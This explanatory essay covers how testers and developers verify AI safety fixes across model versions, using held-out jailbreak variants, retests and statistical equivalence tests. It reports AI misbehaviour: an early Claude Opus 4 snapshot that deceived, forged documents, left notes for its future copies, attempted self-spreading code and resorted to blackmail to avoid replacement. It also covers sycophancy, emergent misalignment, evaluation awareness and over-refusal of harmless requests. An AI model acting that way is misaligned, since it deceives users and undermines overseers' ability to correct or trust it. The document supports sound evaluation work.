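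| Variants | Successes on the old version | Successes on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 20 reported | 11 (55%) | 0 (0%) |
| 40 held out | 21 (53%) | 14 (35%) |

The developer has only the first row and could honestly believe it had solved the problem. The second row shows that the fix removed about a third of the successes among prompts the developer had not seen. The two groups of prompts worked about equally well on the old version, so the difference on the new one is probably not because the reported prompts were easier to block. The team should avoid combining the rows, because the overall drop from 32 successes to 14 would make the fix look more effective against new attacks than it is.

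Held-out variants are hard to keep secret because every prompt a tester sends through a developer's API reaches the developer's servers. Running them on the old version before the fix is final therefore gives the developer access to them. The developer can agree in writing not to train on the variants, or the tester can wait until the fix is final and then run them on both versions, if the old version is still available.

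The tester also has to decide how different the variants should be. For Model K, a reworded instruction on the same web page is a very close variant. An instruction in a different language is further away, and one asking for the user's calendar, hidden in an email attachment, is further still. A fix that blocks only the close variants achieves much less than one that also blocks the distant ones. The tester should define the class of attacks before looking at the results. Otherwise the developer can call any attack that still works a different problem, and the tester can stretch the class to include every new attack.

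Even a well-made held-out set can miss a problem. The GPT-5.5 system card reports how often the model followed OpenAI's cybersecurity policy on difficult examples that did not overlap with the training data. On synthetic examples, GPT-5.5 scored 97.5%, about the same as GPT-5.4 Thinking's 97.3%. On examples from real users, the score fell from 96.4% to 92.8%, so the failure rate doubled. The synthetic examples alone would not have revealed this change. A red teamer's variants may miss problems in the same way if one person invented them all.

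Prompts that were already in the model's training data caused problems when Anthropic was preparing Claude Opus 4 in 2025. An early checkpoint sometimes treated details from a fictional scenario as facts about its own training. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 transcripts from one of its own research papers, which had ended up in the pretraining data. The company then trained the model on prompts from the paper, paired with responses based on how an older model behaved. This largely eliminated the behaviour.

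Anthropic also ran small experiments to see whether the transcripts had affected the model more broadly, and concluded that this was very unlikely. But because Opus 4 had seen the transcripts, Anthropic could no longer rely on that paper's tests for it. Red teamers' prompts can become unreliable in the same way once they are published or used in training, so testers have to keep writing new ones.

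Held-out variants still resemble known attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest attackers. The replays can show whether an old weakness has returned, and the new rounds can reveal attacks that get around the fix. Testers need both, because a developer can pass the replays by blocking only the attacks it has already seen.

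### What a fix can make worse

The easiest way to stop a model from answering dangerous questions is to make it refuse more questions of every kind. OpenAI's biology tests show how much this can increase refusals of harmless questions. The tests measured the models' own refusals, without the monitors that also protect the product.

| Model | Unsafe answers to the most severe requests | Harmless requests refused |
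|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 3.9% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the share of unsafe answers fell by more than half while the share of harmless requests refused doubled. A tester who checked only dangerous requests would have seen a clear improvement and missed the added refusals, which affect users such as biologists with ordinary questions. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, refusals of harmless requests fell but unsafe answers rose, and OpenAI acknowledges a slight regression in safety. These models differ in many other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of any single fix. It does suggest that refusals can be reduced without a large rise in unsafe answers, since GPT-5.5 refused far fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.4 and gave only slightly more unsafe answers.

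A check for side effects should include harmless requests that closely resemble the dangerous ones, because a clumsy fix is most likely to block those. It should also include attacks that the old version resisted, ideally running each one on both versions. A developer that repairs a fault within a day, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, can replay the reported attack before shipping the repair but has little time to look for anything else the repair might have broken.

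### SecureBio's retest of GPT-6.2 Astra

A check on a fix is usually most convincing when the tester who found the problem reruns the test that exposed it. SecureBio was able to do this before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

SecureBio received access on October 26. One of its benchmarks tests whether an agent will help someone get around the safety screening of DNA orders. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, although earlier pre-release checkpoints had refused all of them under the same conditions. SecureBio reported this in its preliminary findings on October 30. On November 6, it received updated launch-candidate configurations, and the updated variant refused 100% of the requests with the classifiers off. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release.

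A rise from 2.1% to 100% on the same benchmark is far too large to be due to chance. Selection bias is not a concern either, because SecureBio used an existing benchmark and did not pick out prompts that had happened to succeed. This is about the strongest evidence possible that the reported behaviour has stopped.

With full production safeguards, the classifiers blocked every request both before and after the fix. A tester with access only to the product would have missed the fault and could not have confirmed the repair. SecureBio argues that the fault still mattered because an attacker could get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users. In either case, the model's own refusals are the protection that remains.

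The perfect score covers requests for only one kind of help, so the model might still be too willing to help with other dangerous biology. Refusing a plain request is also easier than refusing the same request inside a jailbreak. And the true failure rate may not be zero. For example, a score of 2.1% would fit 1 refusal in 48 requests, and if the test had 48 requests, refusing all of them would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6% on similar requests.

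The score also doesn't show whether the updated variant refuses legitimate work on DNA screening. SecureBio's assessment included another benchmark, BioTIER, which contains both hazardous and benign biology questions. Comparing the two variants' answers to the benign ones would be a good way to find out.

In some of the original failures, the model replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one but kept helping with ways to evade screening. SecureBio points out that this substitution lowers the direct risk, but that a user could still apply the same help to a harmful sequence. A fix that checked only for dangerous sequences would have missed these answers.

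It also matters where OpenAI made the change. SecureBio says its variants share the same underlying checkpoint. If OpenAI restored refusals with an instruction rather than through training, the refusals could disappear wherever somebody replaces that instruction. A tester could check by repeating the benchmark with several system prompts.

### AISI's incomplete check of GPT-5.5

AISI also tried to retest a fix before a release but could not because of a configuration problem. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, dated April 23, 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The jailbreak took experts six hours to develop and produced forbidden content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent.

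OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked, because the version it received had a configuration issue. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, since it could have mentioned only the updates.

OpenAI had also hired expert red teamers to attack the cybersecurity safeguards in separate campaigns. In the next paragraph of the card, it reports that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak they found. This statement covers only "these campaigns", so it does not include AISI's jailbreak, though a hurried reader could assume it does. It also leaves out lower-severity findings and any that OpenAI did not verify.

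The statement is useful for the attacks it covers. It says that the reported examples no longer work in the launch configuration, which is more than many announcements of a fix include. It doesn't say that similar attacks would fail. OpenAI makes the same kind of statement about its biology campaigns, in which sustained attacks by experts got harmful answers from the model itself and a classifier caught the serious ones. In those cases the fix is in the system around the model, and the model's weights may be as vulnerable as before.

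OpenAI could have resolved this by sending AISI a corrected version and waiting for the result. Replaying one known attack might have taken a day or two, though searching for new ones would have taken longer. If the launch could not wait, AISI could have replayed the attack on the released product and published the result. Evaluators can help by reporting such gaps themselves. SecureBio, for example, promises to disclose which configurations it had for each test and to say publicly when its access was insufficient.

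The time experts need to find the next working attack is another measure of whether a fix covers the whole class. OpenAI says it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding universal jailbreaks. AISI needed six hours on GPT-5.5 and, three months later, often needed only hours on GPT-5.6, despite the new safeguards. The two figures are not fairly comparable, because for GPT-5.6 OpenAI gave AISI the exact wording of its policy, the monitor's written reasoning and instant feedback from the classifiers, none of which a real attacker would have.

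### Apollo's warning about an early Claude Opus 4

Anthropic checked its own fix to Claude Opus 4 with different tests from the ones that had exposed the problem. It had hired Apollo Research to examine an early snapshot of the model for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot deceived strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. The snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked, but it advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally".

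Anthropic reports that it had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It attributes most of it to the early snapshot obeying harmful system prompts far too readily. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal no matter what. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It doesn't think the omission was the only cause, and it needed several kinds of changes to its fine-tuning to correct the problem.

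Anthropic has fairly good evidence that it corrected this fault. In one evaluation, system prompts asked the model to deceive an app's users, for instance by selling them sham medical products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models. Anthropic says the final model very rarely follows harmful system prompts, and that when it does, someone has usually also written the beginning of its answer.

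There is weaker evidence that the problems Apollo found have been fixed. Anthropic says it has no results from the same evaluations on the final Opus 4. It believes the model now behaves roughly like other deployed models in such situations, based partly on similar scenarios in its automated audits, in which an AI agent plays the user. But Anthropic had said that obedience to system prompts did not explain everything Apollo saw, so correcting it might not have corrected the rest.

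Some of Anthropic's own scenarios in the same system card did not produce reassuring results, so it is hard to be sure that Apollo's would have. Anthropic found that once the model believed it had begun copying itself out of the company's control, it generally continued. The company added specific training against this only very late and says the behaviour is still largely present in the final model. In another test, Opus 4 learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 84% of attempts even when the replacement shared its values, and did so more often than earlier models. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave blackmail as the only alternative to accepting replacement, so the 84% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

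A retest could have compared the two versions even though Apollo's tests were artificial, because both would have faced the same scenarios. Anthropic mentions toy company names such as "SocialMedia Co." as a reason to doubt the absolute level of risk, but that doubt would not have undermined the comparison. Apollo had already built the tests, so running them again would probably have taken little work compared with what it could have settled. Without that retest, it would be wrong to cite Apollo's advice as a verdict on the model that Anthropic released, or to cite the release as evidence that Apollo was satisfied. Apollo had also advised against using the snapshot inside the company, and fixing a later version could not make the snapshot safer to use.

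## Which findings carry over to another version

Nobody reran Apollo's tests on the final Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic had to judge from other evidence how far Apollo's findings about the early snapshot still applied. Developers and testers often make judgements like this because they can't repeat every test on every version. Carrying a finding over means treating it as evidence about another version that nobody has tested in the same way. How safe this is depends on what the tester found and what the developer changed afterwards.

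The most important difference between findings is whether the tester saw something happen or only failed to see it. One sound transcript establishes that a model can do something, but no number of failed attempts establishes that it can't, because someone with a better prompt, more time or another tool might have succeeded.

Findings of weakness tend to go out of date sooner than findings of strength. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried before could solve. A later version trained from the same weights could very probably still solve them. METR also saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions on hard tasks and, on an open-ended research task, focus on poorly chosen measures of success. These weaknesses fit METR's view that the model probably could not automate long research projects. But developers work hard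 to remove such weaknesses, so the next version may not have them.

For the same reason, it often doesn't matter which snapshot produced an impressive result. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours during prerelease testing. Whichever snapshot did this, the released model can almost certainly do it too.

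### How each change affects each finding

In this table, "strong" means that a team can reasonably rely on the inference without a new test. "Weak" means that the inference justifies an expectation, but somebody should still check it. "Void" means that the old finding gives almost no information about the new version.

| Finding about the earlier version | More training | Safety training | New filters | New tools | More computation per answer |
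|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability present | Strong | Strong for the weights; weak for what users can get | Strong for the weights; weak for what users can get | Strong | Strong |
| Capability not found | Weak; void if the training targeted it | Strong if nothing else changed | Strong | Void where the tool helps with the task | Weak |
| Safeguard bypass found | Weak | Weak | Weak; void if it only beat a filter that is now gone | Strong | Weak |
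| Bypass not found | Weak | Weak | Strong if the old filters stay in place | Void for any route the tool opens | Weak |
| Behavioural tendency | Weak | Void if the training targeted it | Strong for the weights; weak for the product | Weak | Weak |

Capabilities survive most changes to a model because developers seldom remove them. Safety training and filters usually keep a capability from users without removing it from the weights.

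A capability that testers did not find may appear when the developer adds training, tools or computing time. Filters don't add capabilities, and safety training shouldn't either. But developers often run safety training alongside other training, and a model that follows instructions better may succeed at tasks it used to fail.

A team that wrongly assumes a known bypass still works loses only the time a few replays take. The harm can be much greater if it wrongly assumes that no bypass exists because earlier testing found none, since an attacker may later find one.

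Adding a filter strengthens a product only if the old protections stay in place, and developers sometimes relax them. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that all users may now search source code for vulnerabilities. It also adjusted them to raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. A tester's note that Fable 5 had blocked such a search would not show how Fable 5.1 responds.

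New features can create ways around a model's rules that no earlier test could have covered. When OpenAI (2024) released its reasoning model o1, it let software developers attach their own message to every prompt from their users, which o1-preview had not allowed. Developers could use this message to bypass the model's rules, so OpenAI trained o1 to rank instructions by who had given them, and wrote new tests. o1 did better than GPT-4o on all but one, which used a developer's message to try to extract a forbidden phrase. GPT-4o withheld the phrase 82% of the time and o1 70%.

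Tendencies carry over poorly because much of post-training is meant to change them. *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic describes rare incidents where Mythos Preview took reckless measures to complete a difficult task. In a few cases, earlier versions of the model also seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic mentions this concealment only for earlier versions, but rare behaviour is hard to rule out in the final version. To be 95% confident that concealment happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions, Anthropic would have to examine about 30,000 sessions with the final version and find no cases.

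Tendencies can also appear to change because a new version reacts differently to being tested. Anthropic examined audit transcripts with tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how far this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

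Awareness of being tested can distort a comparison of the two versions. Suppose that both misbehave in 4% of the transcripts in which awareness plays no part, and never in the others. The audit would then find misbehaviour in 2.6% of the older version's transcripts and 2.3% of the newer one's, because awareness plays a part in more of the newer version's transcripts. Anthropic would measure an improvement of about 12%, even though users would see no improvement.

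### The usual argument for carrying results over

A developer that releases a version without repeating all the tests usually relies, openly or not, on an argument with three premises:

1. The early version was acceptable.
2. The changes since then were small, or only added safety.
3. Changes of that sort can't make an acceptable version unacceptable.

If all three premises are true, the release version is acceptable and a second full round of testing would waste time. Sometimes they are all true, but developers rarely state the third, and the first two are often less well supported than they seem.

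GPT-4 is an early example of a problem with the first premise. Before its release in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at this. ARC did not have access to the final version, which had a longer context window and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to some of the factors that had limited the earlier versions, and wrote that ARC would need to test and fine-tune the deployed model before anyone could reach a reliable judgement.

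ARC's reassuring conclusion was probably right. Later in 2023, its evaluation team tested agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on 12 tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help, and the agents completed only the easiest. But that evidence came after GPT-4's release, and part of the reason the early versions had failed no longer applied when OpenAI launched the model.

This suggests that testers can better carry over a finding that a capability is absent by asking why the earlier model failed and checking whether the reason still applies. Anthropic did something like this for Claude Opus 5.5. It had judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for helping to develop novel chemical or biological weapons because of particular weaknesses. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5, it found that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of those weaknesses.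 The last finding is much more informative than a statement that the two models are similar.

A version that was judged acceptable can also stop looking acceptable even though it hasn't changed. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed this to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, not to any particular fault in the new model. Anyone who had carried over the older "very low" verdict would have been relying on a judgement that Anthropic no longer held.

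### Small changes before release

When OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024, it relied partly on tests of an earlier version. Outside red teamers had tested a near-final checkpoint, and OpenAI had run its "preparedness" evaluations, which look for dangerous capabilities, on the same checkpoint. It ran its own refusal and jailbreak tests on the release version. Between the two versions, o1 had become better at following instructions and producing the right format. OpenAI described these changes as incremental improvements to the same base model and determined that the earlier results still applied.

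Readers of OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) could easily miss that the model tested was not the one released. The passage on scope in the web version lists the checkpoints tested, but in a PDF dated December 5 it lists none and warns only that figures for the production model "may vary slightly". In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had published results for a substantially weaker model under the released model's name. He quotes an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who said that the released o1 was better than the tested checkpoint and followed instructions better.

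Mowshowitz goes too far when he treats nearly the whole card as being about the wrong model, since the refusal and jailbreak tests did use the release. He has a better case on dangerous capabilities, because a model that works as an agent depends on following instructions. He also quotes METR's estimate that about 70% of o1's failures in its agent tests were probably spurious, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly. Suppose a model fails half of its tasks and 70% of those failures are spurious. Fixing half of the spurious failures would raise its success rate from 50% to 67.5% without teaching the model anything new about the tasks themselves.

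Whether such a gain matters depends on how close the model was to a limit. OpenAI's rules at the time barred it from deploying a model rated "high" after safeguards. OpenAI rated o1 "low" for autonomy and cybersecurity, so a moderate improvement there would probably not have changed the decision to release. The rating was already "medium", one level below the limit, for weapons-related risks and persuasion. Even Mowshowitz would have been surprised if o1 had turned out to be "high" in anything. The earlier results therefore probably supported the right decision, but they were a poor guide to the released model's capabilities. OpenAI had also described its preparedness results as a lower bound on risk, and a lower bound measured on a weaker version can't show that a stronger one is safe.

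OpenAI carried over fewer findings for o3-mini, its next small reasoning model. According to the *o3-mini system card*, only the red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants used a near-final checkpoint, and everything else used the final model. It was sensible not to repeat these tests, since tests that need people take the longest to redo. OpenAI claimed only that the "risk recommendations" based on them remained valid. This is easier to defend than claiming the results would be the same, because a score can move by several points without changing a risk level.

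METR's summary is labelled Claude Mythos 5.2, the released model's name, but it describes an early snapshot that METR observed in September, 47 days before the release. METR judged this snapshot to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose answers can be checked, and that finding should hold for the release too. METR also thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. This judgement carries over only weakly, because whether it still holds depends on what Anthropic did to the weights in those 47 days.

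In addition to its September observations, METR refers readers to a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which it published on November 5 and based on much more internal information. When newer evidence like this exists, using it is better than arguing about how much of the old evidence still applies.

### Two models derived from GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 Pro seems to be an ideal case for carrying findings over from GPT-5.5, because it is the same underlying model with a setting that runs computation in parallel when it answers. OpenAI (2026) generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially affect a risk or the safeguards needed.

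The exception is important because Pro uses roughly ten times the usual computation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). Suppose a model solves a dangerous problem in 10% of its attempts. Ten independent attempts would include at least one solution 65% of the time, and a system that can recognise the correct answer would then deliver it. A tester who tried the ordinary model a few times and found nothing could badly underestimate the version with more computation.

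More computation may make a model better or worse at refusing. If a model wrongly complies with a certain request 20% of the time, a system that makes five independent attempts and follows the majority would wrongly comply only about 6% of the time. But if the model's rate is 60%, the system's rate would be 68%. Pro may combine its attempts in another way, so these figures only illustrate why the direction is hard to guess.

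OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5, from June 2026, by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data, and offered it to approved research organisations. Because the training was meant to improve the model at biology, OpenAI reran the biology tests. Rosalind matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all but one of the tests of dangerous biological and chemical capabilities, and scored 63.2% on a benchmark of laboratory work, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also found that Rosalind's cybersecurity capabilities were no higher than GPT-5.5's.

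For AI self-improvement, OpenAI reused GPT-5.5's assessment without retesting. It reasoned that the extra biology data was unrelated to self-improvement and that GPT-5.5 had not reached the "high" threshold. This seems reasonable, since training on biology probably wouldn't teach a model to do AI research. It would be less reasonable if GPT-5.5 had only just missed the threshold, because even a short retest would then have been worthwhile.

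Rosalind does not have the same biology safeguards as GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and deployed it without the automated monitors that block answers in real time. A red team's failure to get past those monitors on GPT-5.5 is therefore not evidence about Rosalind, and OpenAI does not claim that it is. OpenAI still trains Rosalind to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help with biological weapons, but its main protection is to vet customers, watch how they use the model and withdraw access if necessary.

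OpenAI published no evaluation results for Rosalind outside biology, because it considers the model comparable to GPT-5.5 in other areas and gave it the same safety training. This reasoning relies on the third premise, that training a model on one subject, including training it to refuse less, does not change its behaviour on other subjects.

### Training that weakens safeguards by accident

A finding that a model refuses harmful requests may not carry over to a version with further training, even if nobody tried to remove the refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained two chat models further on ordinary, harmless instructions and sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2 model, and from under 6% to over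 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixing safety examples into the training data reduced the damage but did not fully undo it.

These were simple fine-tuning runs on older models, and a developer preparing a release takes much more care, so the numbers are a poor guide to what happens between a near-final checkpoint and launch. But the runs do show that training on harmless data can still change a model in harmful ways.

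In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the new model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared in a control experiment where the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

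The control makes it harder to predict the effect of training from its subject matter alone. It also counts somewhat in Rosalind's favour, because OpenAI trained Rosalind to help scientists with legitimate work. Even a small test of Rosalind's behaviour outside biology would still be better evidence than an argument from its training topic.

Commercial releases can also improve in some areas and get worse in others. Claude Opus 5.5 is a successor to Opus 5, not a later checkpoint of it, so developers may have changed more than they would in the last weeks before a launch. In multi-turn conversations, Anthropic found that the new model handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled surveillance and influence operations worse. When it worked as an agent without the usual production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.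 A team that had tested only the biology conversations could have concluded that the update only made the model safer.

Small gains in ability can also have large consequences. OpenAI points out that errors compound in biological experiments because a project has many steps. A model that gets each of ten independent steps right 80% of the time completes the project 11% of the time. At 90% per step, the completion rate is 35%. A ten-point improvement on a test of single steps would therefore more than triple the chance of completing the project.

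The distance from a threshold matters for the same reason. On one test of protein design, OpenAI proposes 50% correct answers as the level for concern. Testers can safely ignore a small improvement over an early version that scored 20%, but not over one that scored 48%.

### Whether attacks transfer

Evidence is mixed on whether an attack that works on one version also works on another. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used software to find strings of text that made small open models comply with harmful requests. They then added the strings to 388 harmful requests, sent these to commercial models, and counted a success if any of several strings worked.

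| Model attacked | Requests on which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 2.1% |

The attacks transferred well to models the software had never had access to, but a tester who assumed that an attack on Claude 1 would also work on Claude 2 would nearly always have been wrong. The 2.1% shows only that Claude 2 resisted these particular strings. A new search aimed at that model might have found better ones.

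More recent attacks on AI agents have transferred more consistently. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. The organisers turned strong attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Most of the attacks' targets gave way within 10 to 100 queries, and attacks often transferred to other models and tasks. They also found little relationship between a model's robustness and its size, its capability or the computation it used per answer, which is a good reason not to assume that a more capable later version will resist old attacks.

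Competitors could choose and refine their attacks, so the 3% applies to the competition and not to ordinary use. The models came from different developers, and an attack that works across developers' models will probably still work on a single model after a few more weeks of post-training, unless its developer has trained against that attack.

New and known attacks can also give different impressions of the same model. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted known jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-4o. But thezvi notes that attacks in a public jailbreaking arena succeeded modestly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed this to o1 giving better answers once someone had got past its defences. The known-jailbreak results are for the release version, but according to OpenAI's account of its checkpoints, outside red teamers tested the near-final one, so a difference between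 versions could also have contributed.

### Showing that two versions are close enough

Developers can test the third premise by running the same kind of prompts on the tested and release versions. A result of "no significant difference" may mean only that the test was too small to detect one, but teams often report it as evidence that the versions are the same.

Suppose a team sends 100 prompts to each version. Version A violates the policy twice and version B five times. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.44, so the difference is far from significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from B's violation rate being about 2 percentage points lower than A's to 8 points higher, so B could be slightly safer or several times worse. With only ten prompts per version, the team would have been even less likely to find a significant difference, so failing to find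 one does not show that the versions behave the same.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that B is worse than A by at least an equivalence margin, which the team agrees on beforehand. The team accepts B only if the data make this assumption implausible. With too few prompts, B therefore fails the test instead of passing it.

For example, take a violation rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point. The team wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a version that is a full point worse, and an 80% chance of accepting one that is equally safe. The number of prompts needed for each version is approximately:

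n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 2,400

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. The middle part describes how much the two measured rates vary by luck, and the 0.01 is the margin. Here are three possible results if A produces 48 violations in 2,400 prompts, or 2%.

| Violations by B in 2,400 prompts | Difference in points | Upper bound on the difference (one-sided 95%) | p-value of an ordinary test | Conclusion |
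|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 (2.2%) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.69 | B is not worse by as much as the margin |
| 60 (2.5%) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.24 | Undecided |
| 84 (3.5%) | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.0015 | B is worse |

Teams most often misreport the middle row. An ordinary test finds no significant difference there, but B might still be more than a point worse. The honest options are to run more prompts or report the comparison as inconclusive.

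This form of the test is called one-sided, or a non-inferiority test, because it checks only whether B is worse, which is usually what matters before a release. If the team planned to use A's scores to describe B, it might want to show that B is neither worse nor better by a full point, which would take about 3,400 prompts per version.

The calculation also assumes that the two versions are equally safe. If B is half a point worse, which is within the margin, it will pass only about a third of the time with 2,400 prompts. A developer that expects a slight decline therefore needs to use more prompts or accept a high chance of failing.

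A paired comparison can require fewer prompts. If half of each version's violations occur on prompts where the other version also fails, about 1,240 independent prompts are enough.

Replaying 2,400 prompts automatically on two versions is manageable, but a person who spends a minute grading each of the 4,800 answers needs 80 hours, or two working weeks. Long agent tasks and expert conversations are even less practical to repeat in bulk. For those, a team will usually have to rely on a few tests, chosen to check the reasons the early version seemed safe.

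The choice of margin deserves more discussion than the arithmetic. A one-point rise from 2% to 3% is a 50% increase in violations, or 10,000 more per million similar requests. Halving the margin to half a point quadruples the number of prompts needed, to about 9,700 per version. The developer benefits from a wide margin, so the team should agree on the margin with the outside testers before anyone sees the results.

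For some failures, no equivalence margin would be acceptable. If one leak of private files or one usable answer about weapons is serious enough to stop a release, comparing average failure rates is the wrong test. One confirmed transcript of such a failure in the release version should outweigh a passed equivalence test.

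## When a change calls for new tests

A developer that changes its product every few weeks can't repeat every test on every version, or even run an equivalence test on each one, so it needs a rule for deciding which changes require new tests. A trigger is an event that sets off a new round of testing.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, such as six months | Gradual change, and new attacks on an unchanged product | A bad update that ships just after a test | A predictable amount, wasted if nothing has changed |
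| Added training computation | Large gains in ability | Changes that need little or no training, such as a new tool or a weaker filter | Almost nothing to measure |
| A jump on quick benchmarks | Gains in ability from any source | Behaviour that no benchmark measures | Little per run, plus time spent on false alarms |
| A new feature or user group | New ways to misuse the product | Changes in the weights | A lot, because testers often have to design new tests |
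| An incident | Faults that nobody thought to test for | Harm that nobody notices or reports | The harm itself and an urgent investigation |

A calendar rule is the easiest kind for outsiders to check, but it is slow to reveal new faults. If full tests take place every six months, a fault introduced on a random day will stay in the product for an average of three months before the next full test.

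Training computation, which is also easy to count, is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. The fine-tuning that made GPT-4o say AI should enslave humans used only 6,000 examples, and switching off a filter takes no training.

Quick benchmarks can change a developer's view of a model within days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reported that a few days of internal results on Astra, a then-unreleased model, had shown significant advances. Those results, together with expert assessments, led OpenAI to conclude that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its risk framework. A schedule of tests every six months could easily have missed this change.

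A developer should therefore use several triggers and retest when any of them fires. Even then, some changes will set off none of the triggers that operate before release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, although the update had done well on most of the company's checks. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, 2025, and a much more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

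The updated model was sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Before the April update, OpenAI had made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For updates like these, staff often test many small training adjustments separately and then combine them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

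One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce more of whatever earns a high reward, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the new model behaved.

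| Check | What it indicated | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on stored prompts | Generally good results, including on behaviour | None of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | The users seemed to like the model | The measures included the same thumbs-up ratings that the update had trained on |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt the model was slightly off | Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style |

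OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. It reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new product surfaces, so a personality update would probably not have qualified.

OpenAI then had to decide whether a few experts' impressions should outweigh good test results and a favorable user trial. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial deserved less weight than it got, because a model trained to win users' approval will probably do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for users.

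The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

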